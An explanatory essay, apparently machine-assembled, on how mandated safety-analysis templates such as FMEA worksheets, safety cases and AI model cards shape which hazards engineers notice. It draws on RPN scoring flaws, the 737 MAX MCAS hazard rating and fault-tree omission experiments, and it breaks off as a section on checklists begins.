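# How Mandated Analysis Templates Shape What Safety Engineers Notice and Ignore

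## What mandated analysis templates are and what they are said to hide

A mandated analysis template is a format with fixed fields that a regulator, customer or employer requires engineers to use when recording a safety analysis. Many safety researchers suspect that engineers using such a template attend to whatever it has fields for and leave other dangers unexamined. A stronger version of the claim is that the common templates lead engineers to focus on faults they can list part by part and neglect accidents in which every part works.

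*Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) describes a version of this effect among accident investigators. Their assumptions about how accidents happen lead them to focus on some aspects of an accident and away from others. Those assumptions come partly from the method and partly from the investigator's own understanding, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to the method. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this pattern "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find".

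The templates fall into three groups: worksheets, structured arguments and disclosure documents. The best-known worksheet is the one for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists how each part or step can fail, why, and with what effect. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) covered all designated military equipment. Contractors could design their own worksheets as long as they included the information in the standard's example formats. Car manufacturers pass the requirement on to their suppliers. According to IATF's *Latest News* (2026), a page of notices from the task force behind the industry's quality standard, Ford began accepting a joint American and German handbook format for suppliers' FMEAs in 2024, and in June 2026 it updated the approvals those FMEAs need.

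The main structured argument is the safety case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Licensing regimes rely on safety cases. For example, Britain's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* prohibit anyone from operating an offshore production installation until the competent authority has accepted its safety case, and their schedules list what the safety case must contain.

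Disclosure documents are newer and come mostly from AI. A model card is a short document that describes an AI model's intended uses, performance, risks and limitations; a system card is the long safety report that an AI company publishes with a major model. Platforms that host models, such as Hugging Face, offer developers a card template, and legislators have started to add requirements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

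### Why organisations require them

An engineer working from memory will leave things out, and a list of headings is a simple safeguard. A common format also lets people who took no part in an analysis use it. The Department of Defense wanted contractors to code every failure mode according to the hardware breakdown structure, and it wanted maintenance planners, logistics staff and survivability analysts to draw on the same analysis so that none of them had to repeat the work. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) made a related case for AI, which had no standard process for documenting datasets at the time. A datasheet is a set of questions for a dataset's creator to answer. Answers in a common form were meant to make creators more accountable and to help other people reproduce results and choose a dataset that suits their task.

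Accountability is stricter where a licence is at stake. An offshore operator in British waters must follow the procedures in its own safety case, and the authority can enforce them.

A fixed format also makes missing information easier to notice. Carlucci and colleagues analyzed AI developers' published safety frameworks and other public material using a method that requires a named controller for every control action. Four actions had none, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a model. The researchers acknowledge that somebody inside each company may well hold these responsibilities, but a reader of the original prose could easily have missed that no controller was named.

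So the practical choice is usually between one template and another, or between a template alone and a template plus some other kind of search, and abolishing templates is rarely a serious option.

### Hazards and three kinds of failure

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions, whether or not anything has broken. A car following another too closely on a motorway is in a hazardous state even if both drivers get home safely, because the harm needs a further condition, such as the car in front braking suddenly. *System Safety*, in the systems-engineering reference work SEBoK, quotes a similar definition from the US military, which doesn't require anything to have broken either: "a real or potential condition" that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage.

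In a component failure, a part of the system stops doing what its specification calls for. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of a tank that ruptures under operating pressure after moisture gets in and the metal corrodes and weakens.

An interaction failure (or emergent failure) is harm that arises from how parts work together, even though each part meets its specification. The handbook's most everyday example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device therefore disabled cars that were parked on a moving ferry. Both the devices and the ferries worked as designed, but the whole ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

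A goal-directed failure is harm that a system causes by competently pursuing an objective other than the intended one. Leveson and Thomas do not use the term, but one of their cases fits it. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Engineers had designed the aircraft's software to substitute a different missile whenever the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. This was a sound way to hit a target, but the pilot wanted a harmless test. The case could also count as an interaction failure, since no part broke and the categories overlap. However, the objective built into the software was wrong for the occasion, and better coordination between sound parts would not have corrected it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) accounts for this problem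 by listing appropriate goals among the conditions for controlling any system, alongside the ability to act on it, observe it and model it.

### How a template could change what people notice

Templates can help by reminding analysts where to look. In its guide to FMEA for software, NASA gives analysts a list of places to look for faults, from data sampling rates to commands that arrive out of sequence. One entry, "The Improbable", covers events that developers will insist cannot happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, also uses prompts. It looks for unsafe control actions in a diagram of who controls what. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe if it is not given, is given incorrectly, comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong duration. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025)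 credits this division of the search with making unsafe actions easier to see. STPA, which many critics of FMEA prefer, is therefore also a template. A machine-learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), similarly suggests that working through a datasheet's set questions about composition, collection and uses should help the dataset's creators anticipate ethical problems.

A missing field may instead let people forget. Some gaps are deliberate. The 1980 military standard did not apply to software, and NASA's sample ground rules for an FMEA leave out failures caused by human error, along with electrical wiring, tubing and mounting brackets. The same NASA guide lists operator mistakes among its examples of failure modes, so an analyst could include them or leave them out. When an exclusion is written down, a reviewer can at least read it and object.

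Gaps that come from a method's underlying model of accidents are harder to spot. Thomas writes that "Accident Models Constrain the Methods We Use", so a method that treats accidents as chains of failure events leaves out behaviour that engineers intended and specified. According to Leveson and Thomas, analysing a system part by part is safe only when the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system, are free of feedback loops and other indirect influences, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine two parts at a time. The electromechanical equipment of earlier decades met these conditions closely enough, but software-intensive systems often do not.

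Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its legs deployed as planned, sensors picked up vibration within the design limits, a momentary signal reached the computer as required, and the computer shut down the descent engines as specified, while the craft was still some 40 metres up. No component had failed, but an FMEA form would not necessarily have hidden the problem. NASA's software version includes a table for bad data that lists "wrong" as a fault type, so an analyst who reached the touchdown signal could have entered a false reading and traced its effect to the engines. Only observing analysts at work can show whether they do this in practice.

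In the third route, whatever fields the form has, completing it takes time, and the completed form may earn an approval that removes the reason to keep looking. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, recorded 29.5 hours of staff time for an FMEA of one hospital's lung radiotherapy service, even though a facilitator had prepared much of it in advance. They cite other radiotherapy FMEAs that took 75 and 258 hours. The work can take from a few weeks to a few months, according to *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*. These figures do not show that the FMEAs took time away from a better kind of search, since nobody recorded what the staff would otherwise have done.

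Approval is the greater worry, because an offshore operator with an accepted safety case may start production, and looking for more hazards then adds cost and may bring bad news. Britain's offshore Regulations try to counter this by requiring reviews every five years and letting the regulator order revisions. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) warn that hospital teams may aim to lower their risk priority numbers, the scores that rank the rows of an FMEA, and lose sight of the patients. A finished form can also go unused. In the foreword to its own standard, the Department of Defense conceded that the greatest criticism of the analysis was probably "its limited use in improving designs", and blamed analysts who worked too late and in isolation from the designers.

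These effects call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them. An extra field may help people who would otherwise forget something, but it also lengthens the form, which worsens the problem of time.

### What would count as evidence

One way to test a template's effect is to have people analyse the same system with different templates. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. Participants who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA and 21% higher than those who used fault trees. They also needed 22 minutes more on average than the FMEA users, whereas Leveson and Thomas state that STPA took much less time than the traditional methods. Even a clear difference in what people find may not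 come from the template's fields, because each method also has its own training, diagrams and vocabulary.

Giving the same template to different people shows how much the results depend on who fills it in. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts using the same sources and methods would plausibly draw different control structures and identify different hazards. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's radiotherapy study, team members independently scored 34 prepared failure modes on ten-point scales. For half of the failure modes, scores for severity, occurrence or detectability were spread over more than five points. The team members were rating failure modes that had already been identified, and disagreement about which ones to list could be larger or smaller. If teams using the same template differ as much as teams using different templates, the template has only a weak influence.

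Researchers can also compare completed forms with incident records. Shebl and colleagues did this for two hospital teams that had each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' database, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. Gilmore and Rowbottom found that their team's failure modes did not cover 13 of 38 reported incidents. Six of those 13 were delays and three were problems with appointment times.

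Such counts are rough because staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, reporting systems caught about 6% of the adverse events that a systematic review of patient records found. The antibiotic incidents also happened before the teams met, so the exercise tested whether people recalled known problems. Incidents that happen after a team has finished its form would be a fairer test of foresight.

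An omission also does not prove that the form caused it. An omitted dose is about as easy to enter in an FMEA as any failure, because the step is giving the drug and the failure is that nobody gives it. Both teams left it out although the worksheet had room for it, which suggests that the cause was the people, their discussion or the way they had mapped the process. The form is more plausibly to blame for missed delays in radiotherapy, because a delay can build up across many steps and belong to no single row. However, Gilmore and Rowbottom did not test that explanation, and their facilitator had drafted most of the list before colleagues saw it. To attribute an omission to a template, a researcher would have to show that comparable people, given the same system and the same amount of time, notice the danger when they use a different form or none.

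## How an FMEA worksheet turns a system into rows and scores

FMEA grew out of American military reliability work in the mid-twentieth century, although accounts of its origin conflict. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949 and notes that writers disagree about the year and the organisation. It is usually traced to MIL-P-1629, a military procedure of 9 November 1949, but few people seem to have read it. Jimmy123, in *History of FMEA*, a thread on a forum for quality engineers, asked who had seen the document. Mohr (2002), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, a set of training slides, instead credits reliability engineers at SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers.

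The 1980 military standard is easier to examine. Standards.ie's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980), lists it as withdrawn in August 1998. Richard Harpster, commenting on Barsalou's article, wrote that it still appears as a requirement in military quotations and that some of its flaws remain in today's standards.

### Filling in the worksheet

Under the Department of Defense standard, the analyst first describes what the system does in each phase of a mission and draws block diagrams of how its parts depend on one another. The analyst then decides whether to list hardware, functions, or both, as a complex system may require. A hardware FMEA lists physical items, such as relays and valves, and usually works upwards from the smallest parts. A functional FMEA lists the outputs that each item should produce and usually works downwards from the whole system.

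Each row covers one way an item or function can go wrong. Mohr's slides include a row for a relay in a headlamp circuit. The failure mode is that the relay's contacts stay open after a command to close. The causes are corrosion, a manufacturing defect or a failed coil. The effect is the loss of forward light, and possibly a collision with an unlit obstacle. In the last column, the analyst proposes a circuit whose lamps stay on if the relay fails, with a timer to protect the battery, or a design with no relay. FMEA handles this kind of problem well because one part has a clear job and a single fault leads directly to a harm and a remedy.

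The military worksheet has more columns. The statement of function covers what the item does and what it does for neighbouring items. To find failure modes, analysts check each output against a short list: operating too early, failing to operate on time, operating intermittently, failing to stop on time, losing output, producing degraded output, and anything peculiar to the system. They then trace the effects on the item, the next level up, and the whole system. Two further columns record how someone would discover the failure and what would compensate for it, including operator actions.

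Severity comes next, in four categories from minor to catastrophic, based on the worst potential consequence. The standard gives first priority to eliminating failure modes in the two worst categories. For finer ranking, the military criticality worksheet that Mohr reproduces has a formula:

criticality of a failure mode = β × α × λ × t

λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that this form leads to the stated effect, and t is the operating time. If the estimates are sound, the product is roughly the number of such events to expect. Many civilian FMEAs use the risk priority number (RPN) instead. The team scores severity, occurrence and detection, typically from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores.

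The final military report must include a separate list of all single failure points, meaning items whose failure alone would bring down the system. Mohr warns that this list can distort priorities, because owners who learn how many single failure points they have often panic, demand backups for everything and lose sight of "other, possibly deadlier, system threats". This is a practitioner's observation, not a measurement, but it is close to the effect that critics of templates worry about.

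### What does not fit in a row

Mohr works through an old pressure cooker with two protections, a thermostat that cuts the power and a safety valve that releases steam. If the thermostat sticks closed, the cooker keeps heating, but the valve protects the cook. If the valve sticks closed, the thermostat protects the cook. So Mohr's worksheet lists "no immediate effect" for both failures, with a potential explosion in brackets. An explosion requires both faults at once, but the worksheet has no row for the pair.

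The rows look like this because analysts treat each failure as the only one in the system. This keeps the work manageable, since a worksheet with 21 rows has 210 possible pairs of failures and 1,330 possible triples. The military standard makes exceptions. If nobody could detect a first failure, the analyst must consider what a second would do, and must also identify multiple failures that could be catastrophic or critical. NASA's sample ground rules for software FMEA treat two simultaneous component failures as credible when the hazard is catastrophic, but not three. So an FMEA can cover combinations, but somebody has to think of them first, with little help from the worksheet.

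Timing problems are harder to record when every part works correctly. In an example from NASA's guide, a high-rise building's ventilation system has large air dampers that open slowly. If the air handler starts before they are open, the suction can make them implode. This can happen even when the dampers open at their normal speed and the air handler starts on command. An analyst could enter "air handler starts too early", and the standard's list of failure conditions encourages such entries. But "too early" implies that somebody has specified a delay. If nobody has, the analyst has no failure to list for either machine.

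A wrong requirement, correctly implemented, causes the same difficulty. Under the military standard, analysts derive failure modes from the stated requirements, so an output that meets a bad requirement does not count as a failure. Mohr's broader definition of a fault includes "operation in an undesired manner, regardless of cause". This would cover a bad requirement, but only if somebody had already noticed that the specified behaviour is undesirable. The analyst starts from a column that states the intended function, and the worksheet has no column for whether that function is the right one.

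### A worksheet for a collision-avoidance system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, published a complete worksheet for a car's forward collision-avoidance system. The system uses radar and a camera to look for obstacles, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. Beer, who had 20 years' experience in industry, divided it into a collision controller, a brake controller and an engine torque controller, and filled in 21 rows. The three scores run from 1 to 5, so the highest possible RPN is 125. These seven rows show the range:

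| Row | Failure mode | Cause entered | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong estimate of collision probability | Software defect | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| 9 | Manual brake fails to take over from automatic brake | Software defect in handling events or queues | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | Wrong calculation of an object's speed | Wrong specification or implementation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
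| 12 | System keeps running when it should stop | Software defect in activation or deactivation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| 18 | Engine torque does not fall | Software defect in recognising the system's state | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | Warning display fails | Software defect | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| 21 | Attacker poses as a measuring device | Encryption problem or security breach | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

Row 21 is the only one with a deliberate adversary. It has the top severity score but the lowest RPN on the sheet, below that of a broken warning display. Sulaman and colleagues noticed this and called the RPN "in some cases misleading". The RPN is low mainly because the occurrence score is 1, which stands for a probability of 0.01%. Such a probability suits a defect that appears occasionally, but an attacker chooses when to strike, and the score could go out of date as soon as somebody publishes a working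 method. Even if Beer had given the attack the maximum occurrence score of 5, its RPN would have been 75, below the three software faults that reach 80.

The worksheet does give the attack its own row, with a security test, and the researchers say that the design must block such intrusions, for instance by encrypting signals. But if a team worked strictly by rank, a low RPN could move that row to the end of the queue.

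The paper also describes its detection scale backwards. It defines 1 as a very low chance that current controls will catch the cause and 5 as a very high chance, so a defect that testers would almost certainly find would get a higher RPN than one they would miss. Beer used the scale the other way round. Row 9 gets a 4 because reviews and tests have only a 20–39% chance of finding the defect, and the researchers add that lower detectability means more risk. The rankings therefore make sense as they stand, but a team that followed the printed definition would get a very different list. With the detection scores reversed, row 1 drops from 80 to 16, and three rows tie for first at 24. The attack stays at 15 because its detection score of 3 is the middle of the scale.

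Row 2 lists "erroneous specification" as a cause, so a worksheet can record a bad requirement, but here it explains a visibly wrong output, a miscalculated speed. Analysts are more likely to miss a hazard in which every output looks right. As the researchers describe the system, a driver who intervenes during automatic braking also switches off collision avoidance for that encounter. If the driver presses the pedal and then lets go, the handover has worked and the automatic system has stopped as specified, but the car may still be heading for the obstacle. No row covers a handover or shutdown that succeeds at the wrong moment, although several cover one that fails.

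### Multiplying the scores

Critics of the RPN object to multiplying severity, occurrence and detection scores because these scores are usually ordinal, which means they give an order but not the distances between ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues examined the arithmetic as part of their hospital study and conclude that multiplying such scores violates the properties of the scales.

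Suppose the team behind the collision-avoidance worksheet relabels its severity levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 instead of 1 to 5. The order of the levels and the team's judgment of each failure stay the same, but the attack's RPN rises from 15 to 30, which moves it above seven other rows. A ranking that depends on the team's choice of labels is a weak basis for deciding what to fix.

Shebl and colleagues also report four problems that Bowles, an earlier critic, identified. On 10-point scales the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different products are possible, so 88% of the range is empty. No multiple of 11 can occur, because no score has 11 as a factor. The gaps between possible values are also uneven. The four highest values are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. A drop of 100 points may be one step near the top of the scale but many near the bottom.

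Many combinations of judgements also produce the same number. Scores of 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection. In the collision-avoidance worksheet, 21 rows share only nine RPN values. Rows 12 and 18 both score 24, although one has a severity of 4 and a moderate chance of detection, and the other has a severity of 3 and a lower chance of detection.

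A third problem is that the effect of changing one score depends on the other two. Raising severity by one point increases the RPN by the product of the occurrence and detection scores. For example, a failure mode with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 8 has an RPN of 192, as does one with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 8. One more point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second to only 216. Disagreement about the severity of a common, hard-to-detect nuisance can therefore change the ranking more than the same disagreement about a rare disaster.

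Bowles's last objection is that comparing RPNs generally requires a way to weigh a reduction on one scale against a reduction on another, such as deciding whether it is worth more to make a failure less severe or easier to detect. Multiplying the scores makes them interchangeable even though no one has decided that they are.

A team can list failure modes in an FMEA without calculating an RPN, so these flaws don't come from the listing itself. Under the 1980 military standard, teams prioritize failures by severity first, so a catastrophic attack would have gone in the top group however rare it seemed.

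### Action priority tables

The car industry dropped the RPN in 2019, when the American and German industry bodies AIAG and VDA published a joint FMEA handbook. It replaced AIAG's own manual and made what Barsalou calls "the biggest changes in decades". Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they look up the combination in a table that gives an action priority of high, medium or low. Severity carries the most weight, followed by occurrence, then detection.

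This removes the invalid multiplication, and a good detection score can no longer cancel out a severe effect so easily. The scores themselves are as uncertain as before. A row with the lowest occurrence score gets a low priority whatever its severity. The handbook reserves that score for causes the design has made impossible, so a careful team should rarely give it to an attack. A team that finds the attack far-fetched might do so anyway, and the row would again get a low priority. The table also has only three outcomes, so many different rows share the same priority and the team still needs another way to choose among the high ones.

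Action priority only sorts rows that somebody has already written, so it cannot make up for a combination of faults or a bad requirement that was never entered in the worksheet. Harpster criticizes the handbook for a different reason, arguing that it took over a flawed German method and did not really merge the two traditions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a rating that came before the worksheet

In aviation, an earlier judgement can determine whether engineers have to do an FMEA at all. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines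 one crashed in March 2019, killing 157. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, false angle-of-attack readings activated MCAS on both flights.

Before certification, Boeing carried out a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers consider what would happen if a function were lost or went wrong and rate the result minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training depend on the rating. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the permitted likelihood as one in a billion for a catastrophic condition and one in ten million for a major one.

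Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight "major". According to a passage of KNKT's findings that AirInsight reproduces, that rating did not require an FMEA or a fault tree analysis of the condition; only a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" rating did.

Boeing based the rating on how it expected pilots to respond. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, it assumed that crews would readily recognise an unintended movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force immediately, and follow procedures they had memorised. Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models. In late 2012 it tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have, which at the time was by at most 0.6 degrees.

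The simulation left out the cause of the movement. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also set off a stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing did not simulate these warnings because it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced a much clearer problem than the pilots in the air. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. Recovery was possible, since a different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and eventually switched off the electric trim. But the NTSB found that the crews on that flight and the two accident flights responded differently from one another and from Boeing's assumptions.

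In March 2016, Boeing raised the maximum movement at low speeds to 2.5 degrees but kept the "major" rating, reasoning that the high-speed case was more serious and had barely changed. Accounts of the retesting are hard to reconcile. AirlineRatings, summarising the Indonesian findings, reports that Boeing did not simulate the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. But KNKT also records in its report that Boeing evaluated the maximum command at low speed in the simulator and rated it minor. In a passage quoted by AirlineRatings, KNKT called the assumptions "incorrect and inconsistent" with the "major" rating once MCAS activated repeatedly.

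An FMEA might still have missed the problem. The first part of the row is easy to write: an angle-of-attack sensor reads falsely high, MCAS moves the stabiliser, and the nose goes down. Tracing the sensor fault to its other effects should also have brought up the stick shaker and the alerts, which is an argument for doing the worksheet. But the compensating-provisions column would have prompted the same entry, that the pilots will trim and follow the procedure, and the analyst could have settled on the same severity. The NTSB addressed that assumption by recommending that manufacturers consider every alert and indication that might accompany a failure before relying on pilots to respond correctly.

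### How defenders widen the worksheet

Defenders of FMEA reply that many of its supposed blind spots come from narrow use. Interfaces, for example, can have their own rows. The 1980 standard requires analysts to identify interface failure modes, and Mohr tells them to treat interfaces as parts of the system at every level. Mohr gives the example of an engine belt that drives both the water pump and the power steering. An analyst who divides the car into cooling and steering could leave the belt out of both. Beer's worksheet has five interface rows, including one for a torque controller that stays active when it should not.

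This is a good answer to the criticism that FMEA considers parts only in isolation, but a weaker one when the exchange between two parts works. An interface row usually covers a signal that is missing, late or wrong, and the signal to the air handler in NASA's example has none of these faults.

Functional and software FMEA go further because an analyst who starts from outputs can write a row without first finding a broken part. NASA's software guide has a table for events that includes timing and order among the possible faults. One of its event categories, "unexpected but correct", comes close to describing a working part that acts at the wrong time. Analysts who follow the guide also describe normal operation, write down every assumption and discuss both with people from other specialisms. These steps could have exposed the missing delay for the dampers, or prompted somebody to ask what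 pilots would see and hear when a sensor failed.

NASA acknowledges that software FMEA is tedious and depends on the analyst's knowledge, and that an incomplete list of failure modes is of questionable benefit. The wider versions rely more on discussion and less on the columns, so their success would reflect the people using the worksheet more than the worksheet itself.

Defenders also reply that FMEA was never meant to be used alone. The 1980 standard treats it as support for a separate safety programme, and Mohr presents it as a complement to fault tree analysis, in which an analyst can combine the stuck thermostat and the stuck valve as causes of a single explosion. Sulaman and colleagues also suggest using the two methods together, because FMEA handles only one cause of an effect at a time.

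The argument is sound as long as engineers use the other methods. In aircraft certification, the functional hazard assessment, the FMEA and the fault tree are meant to complement one another, but for MCAS, whether the last two were required depended on the first. A mistaken assumption about pilots in the hazard assessment led to a "major" rating. That rating made the FMEA and the fault tree optional, even though they might have exposed the mistake.

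## How a printed list of causes affects the causes people consider

Reviewers of a finished safety analysis have to judge how much is missing, and psychologists have tested how well people do this. Their best-known experiment used a fault tree, a diagram with a branch for each group of causes. Andrews and Lunt explain in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* that engineers use these trees to find the smallest combinations of component failures that would cause the unwanted event at the top, and to calculate that event's probability or frequency.

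### The car that would not start

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to divide the delays among the causes on a printed tree. The full tree had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. It also had a category for "all other problems". Two smaller groups got trees with three of the six branches missing. The researchers told all the students that the listed categories probably did not cover every possibility.

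A person who noticed the gaps would move the share of the missing causes into "all other problems". Students with the full tree gave 7.8% of delays to that category and another 39% to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. A group whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given "other" 46.8%, but it gave only 14%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report similar results for the second student group and for professional car mechanics:

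| Group with the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the gaps | "Other" as they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the deleted branches' share went to the branches still on the page. In the first student group, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. Removing the three branches from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to 100% also gives 43.2% for the battery, and it gives 12.8% for "other", close to the 14% the group chose. On average, then, these students answered almost as if the deleted causes did not exist.

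The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to missing causes as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing causes' share into "other", while students with the same tree moved about 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the difference could be due to chance. Even the mechanics left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

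A second study produced the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. If reviewers of a hazard analysis react the same way, an incomplete list could make the whole system look safer to them, as well as distorting how they rank its dangers.

The "correct" figures in the table come from other people's estimates, since nobody counted actual breakdowns. So we can't tell from the experiment whether the students with the full tree were right about cars. But people did give different answers about the same cars when they had different lists in front of them.

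### Why "other" stays too small

The simplest explanation is that people forget causes the list leaves out. People judge a cause as likely when examples come to mind easily, which psychologists call availability, and the phrase "all other problems" brings fewer examples to mind than the word "ignition" does.

The categories may also be ambiguous. Someone whose tree has no ignition branch may think of worn spark plugs but file them under "engine", which makes the figure for "other" too low even though the person did not overlook the cause. For a safety team, misfiling a cause would be a much smaller problem than overlooking it, because a failure in the wrong row is still on the worksheet.

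Or people may trust whoever drew the tree, since it is reasonable to assume that a cause an expert left out is rare. If so, people are making a sensible inference from the list when they give "other" a low figure, and telling them where the list came from should change that figure.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They tested trust by varying the credibility of the tree's cover story, availability by observing people generate causes, and ambiguity by observing people sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguity made them worse wherever a tree's designers could not remove it. Trust explained none of the shortfall, although participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree should contain. This doesn't entirely settle the matter for mandated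 templates, because an engineer's deference to a regulator's official form could be stronger than a participant's trust in a cover story.

Doctors show the same bias when they diagnose patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided a probability of 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50% on average. The others had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

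These doctors knew about appendicitis. They also did better than the students did with the car. The doctors gave the unlisted causes 50 of the 69 points that the longer list implied, while the first student group gave them 14 of 47. Still, leaving a line off the form nearly doubled the probability the doctors gave to an unrelated diagnosis.

Forgetting cannot fully explain the effect, which also appears when the alternatives are too obvious to forget. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live for one to ten years, or live longer than that. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% rather than 100%. The researchers conclude that people give extra weight to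 the possibilities a question specifies and too little to those it leaves out. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to read the question as a hint about the answer.

All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Listing a possibility on a form can keep people from overlooking it, but it can also lead them to overestimate its likelihood, so a longer list won't automatically produce better estimates.

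The wording also affected medical decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. When the description ended by naming sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% of the students recommended a head scan. When it named four more diagnoses, including an infection inside the skull, 32% did. Engineers face a similar choice when they decide which failures to test for, but the study did not include engineers.

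### Expertise and the search for further causes

In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. This matches the mechanics' partial adjustment and makes it less likely that the mechanics outperformed the students by chance.

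Asking people to generate further causes themselves might reduce the bias if it comes from what they can call to mind, and Dubé-Rioux and Russo tested this remedy on professional managers in 1988. But it can also make the bias worse. In a later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who generated more causes gave "other" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. They found the longer task harder and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other causes are rare.

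In two further experiments in the same article, this happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. So a brainstorm before a hazard review is probably more useful with experienced engineers than with newcomers, who may struggle to think of causes and conclude from this that the list is nearly complete.

Redelmeier and colleagues suggest a slightly different exercise, breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. An FMEA team could do this with "software defect", the cause in several rows of the collision-avoidance worksheet, by asking separately about, for example, a late signal, a stale reading and a wrong unit. The exercise still depends on someone knowing what the category might contain.

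### Searching with a checklist

Estimating how much a list omits is a different task from using the list to search for a problem. Medical researchers have studied the search task closely because they can use simulated patients or X-rays with known right answers. The most direct test of a list's effect compares cases where the right answer is on the list with cases where it is missing.

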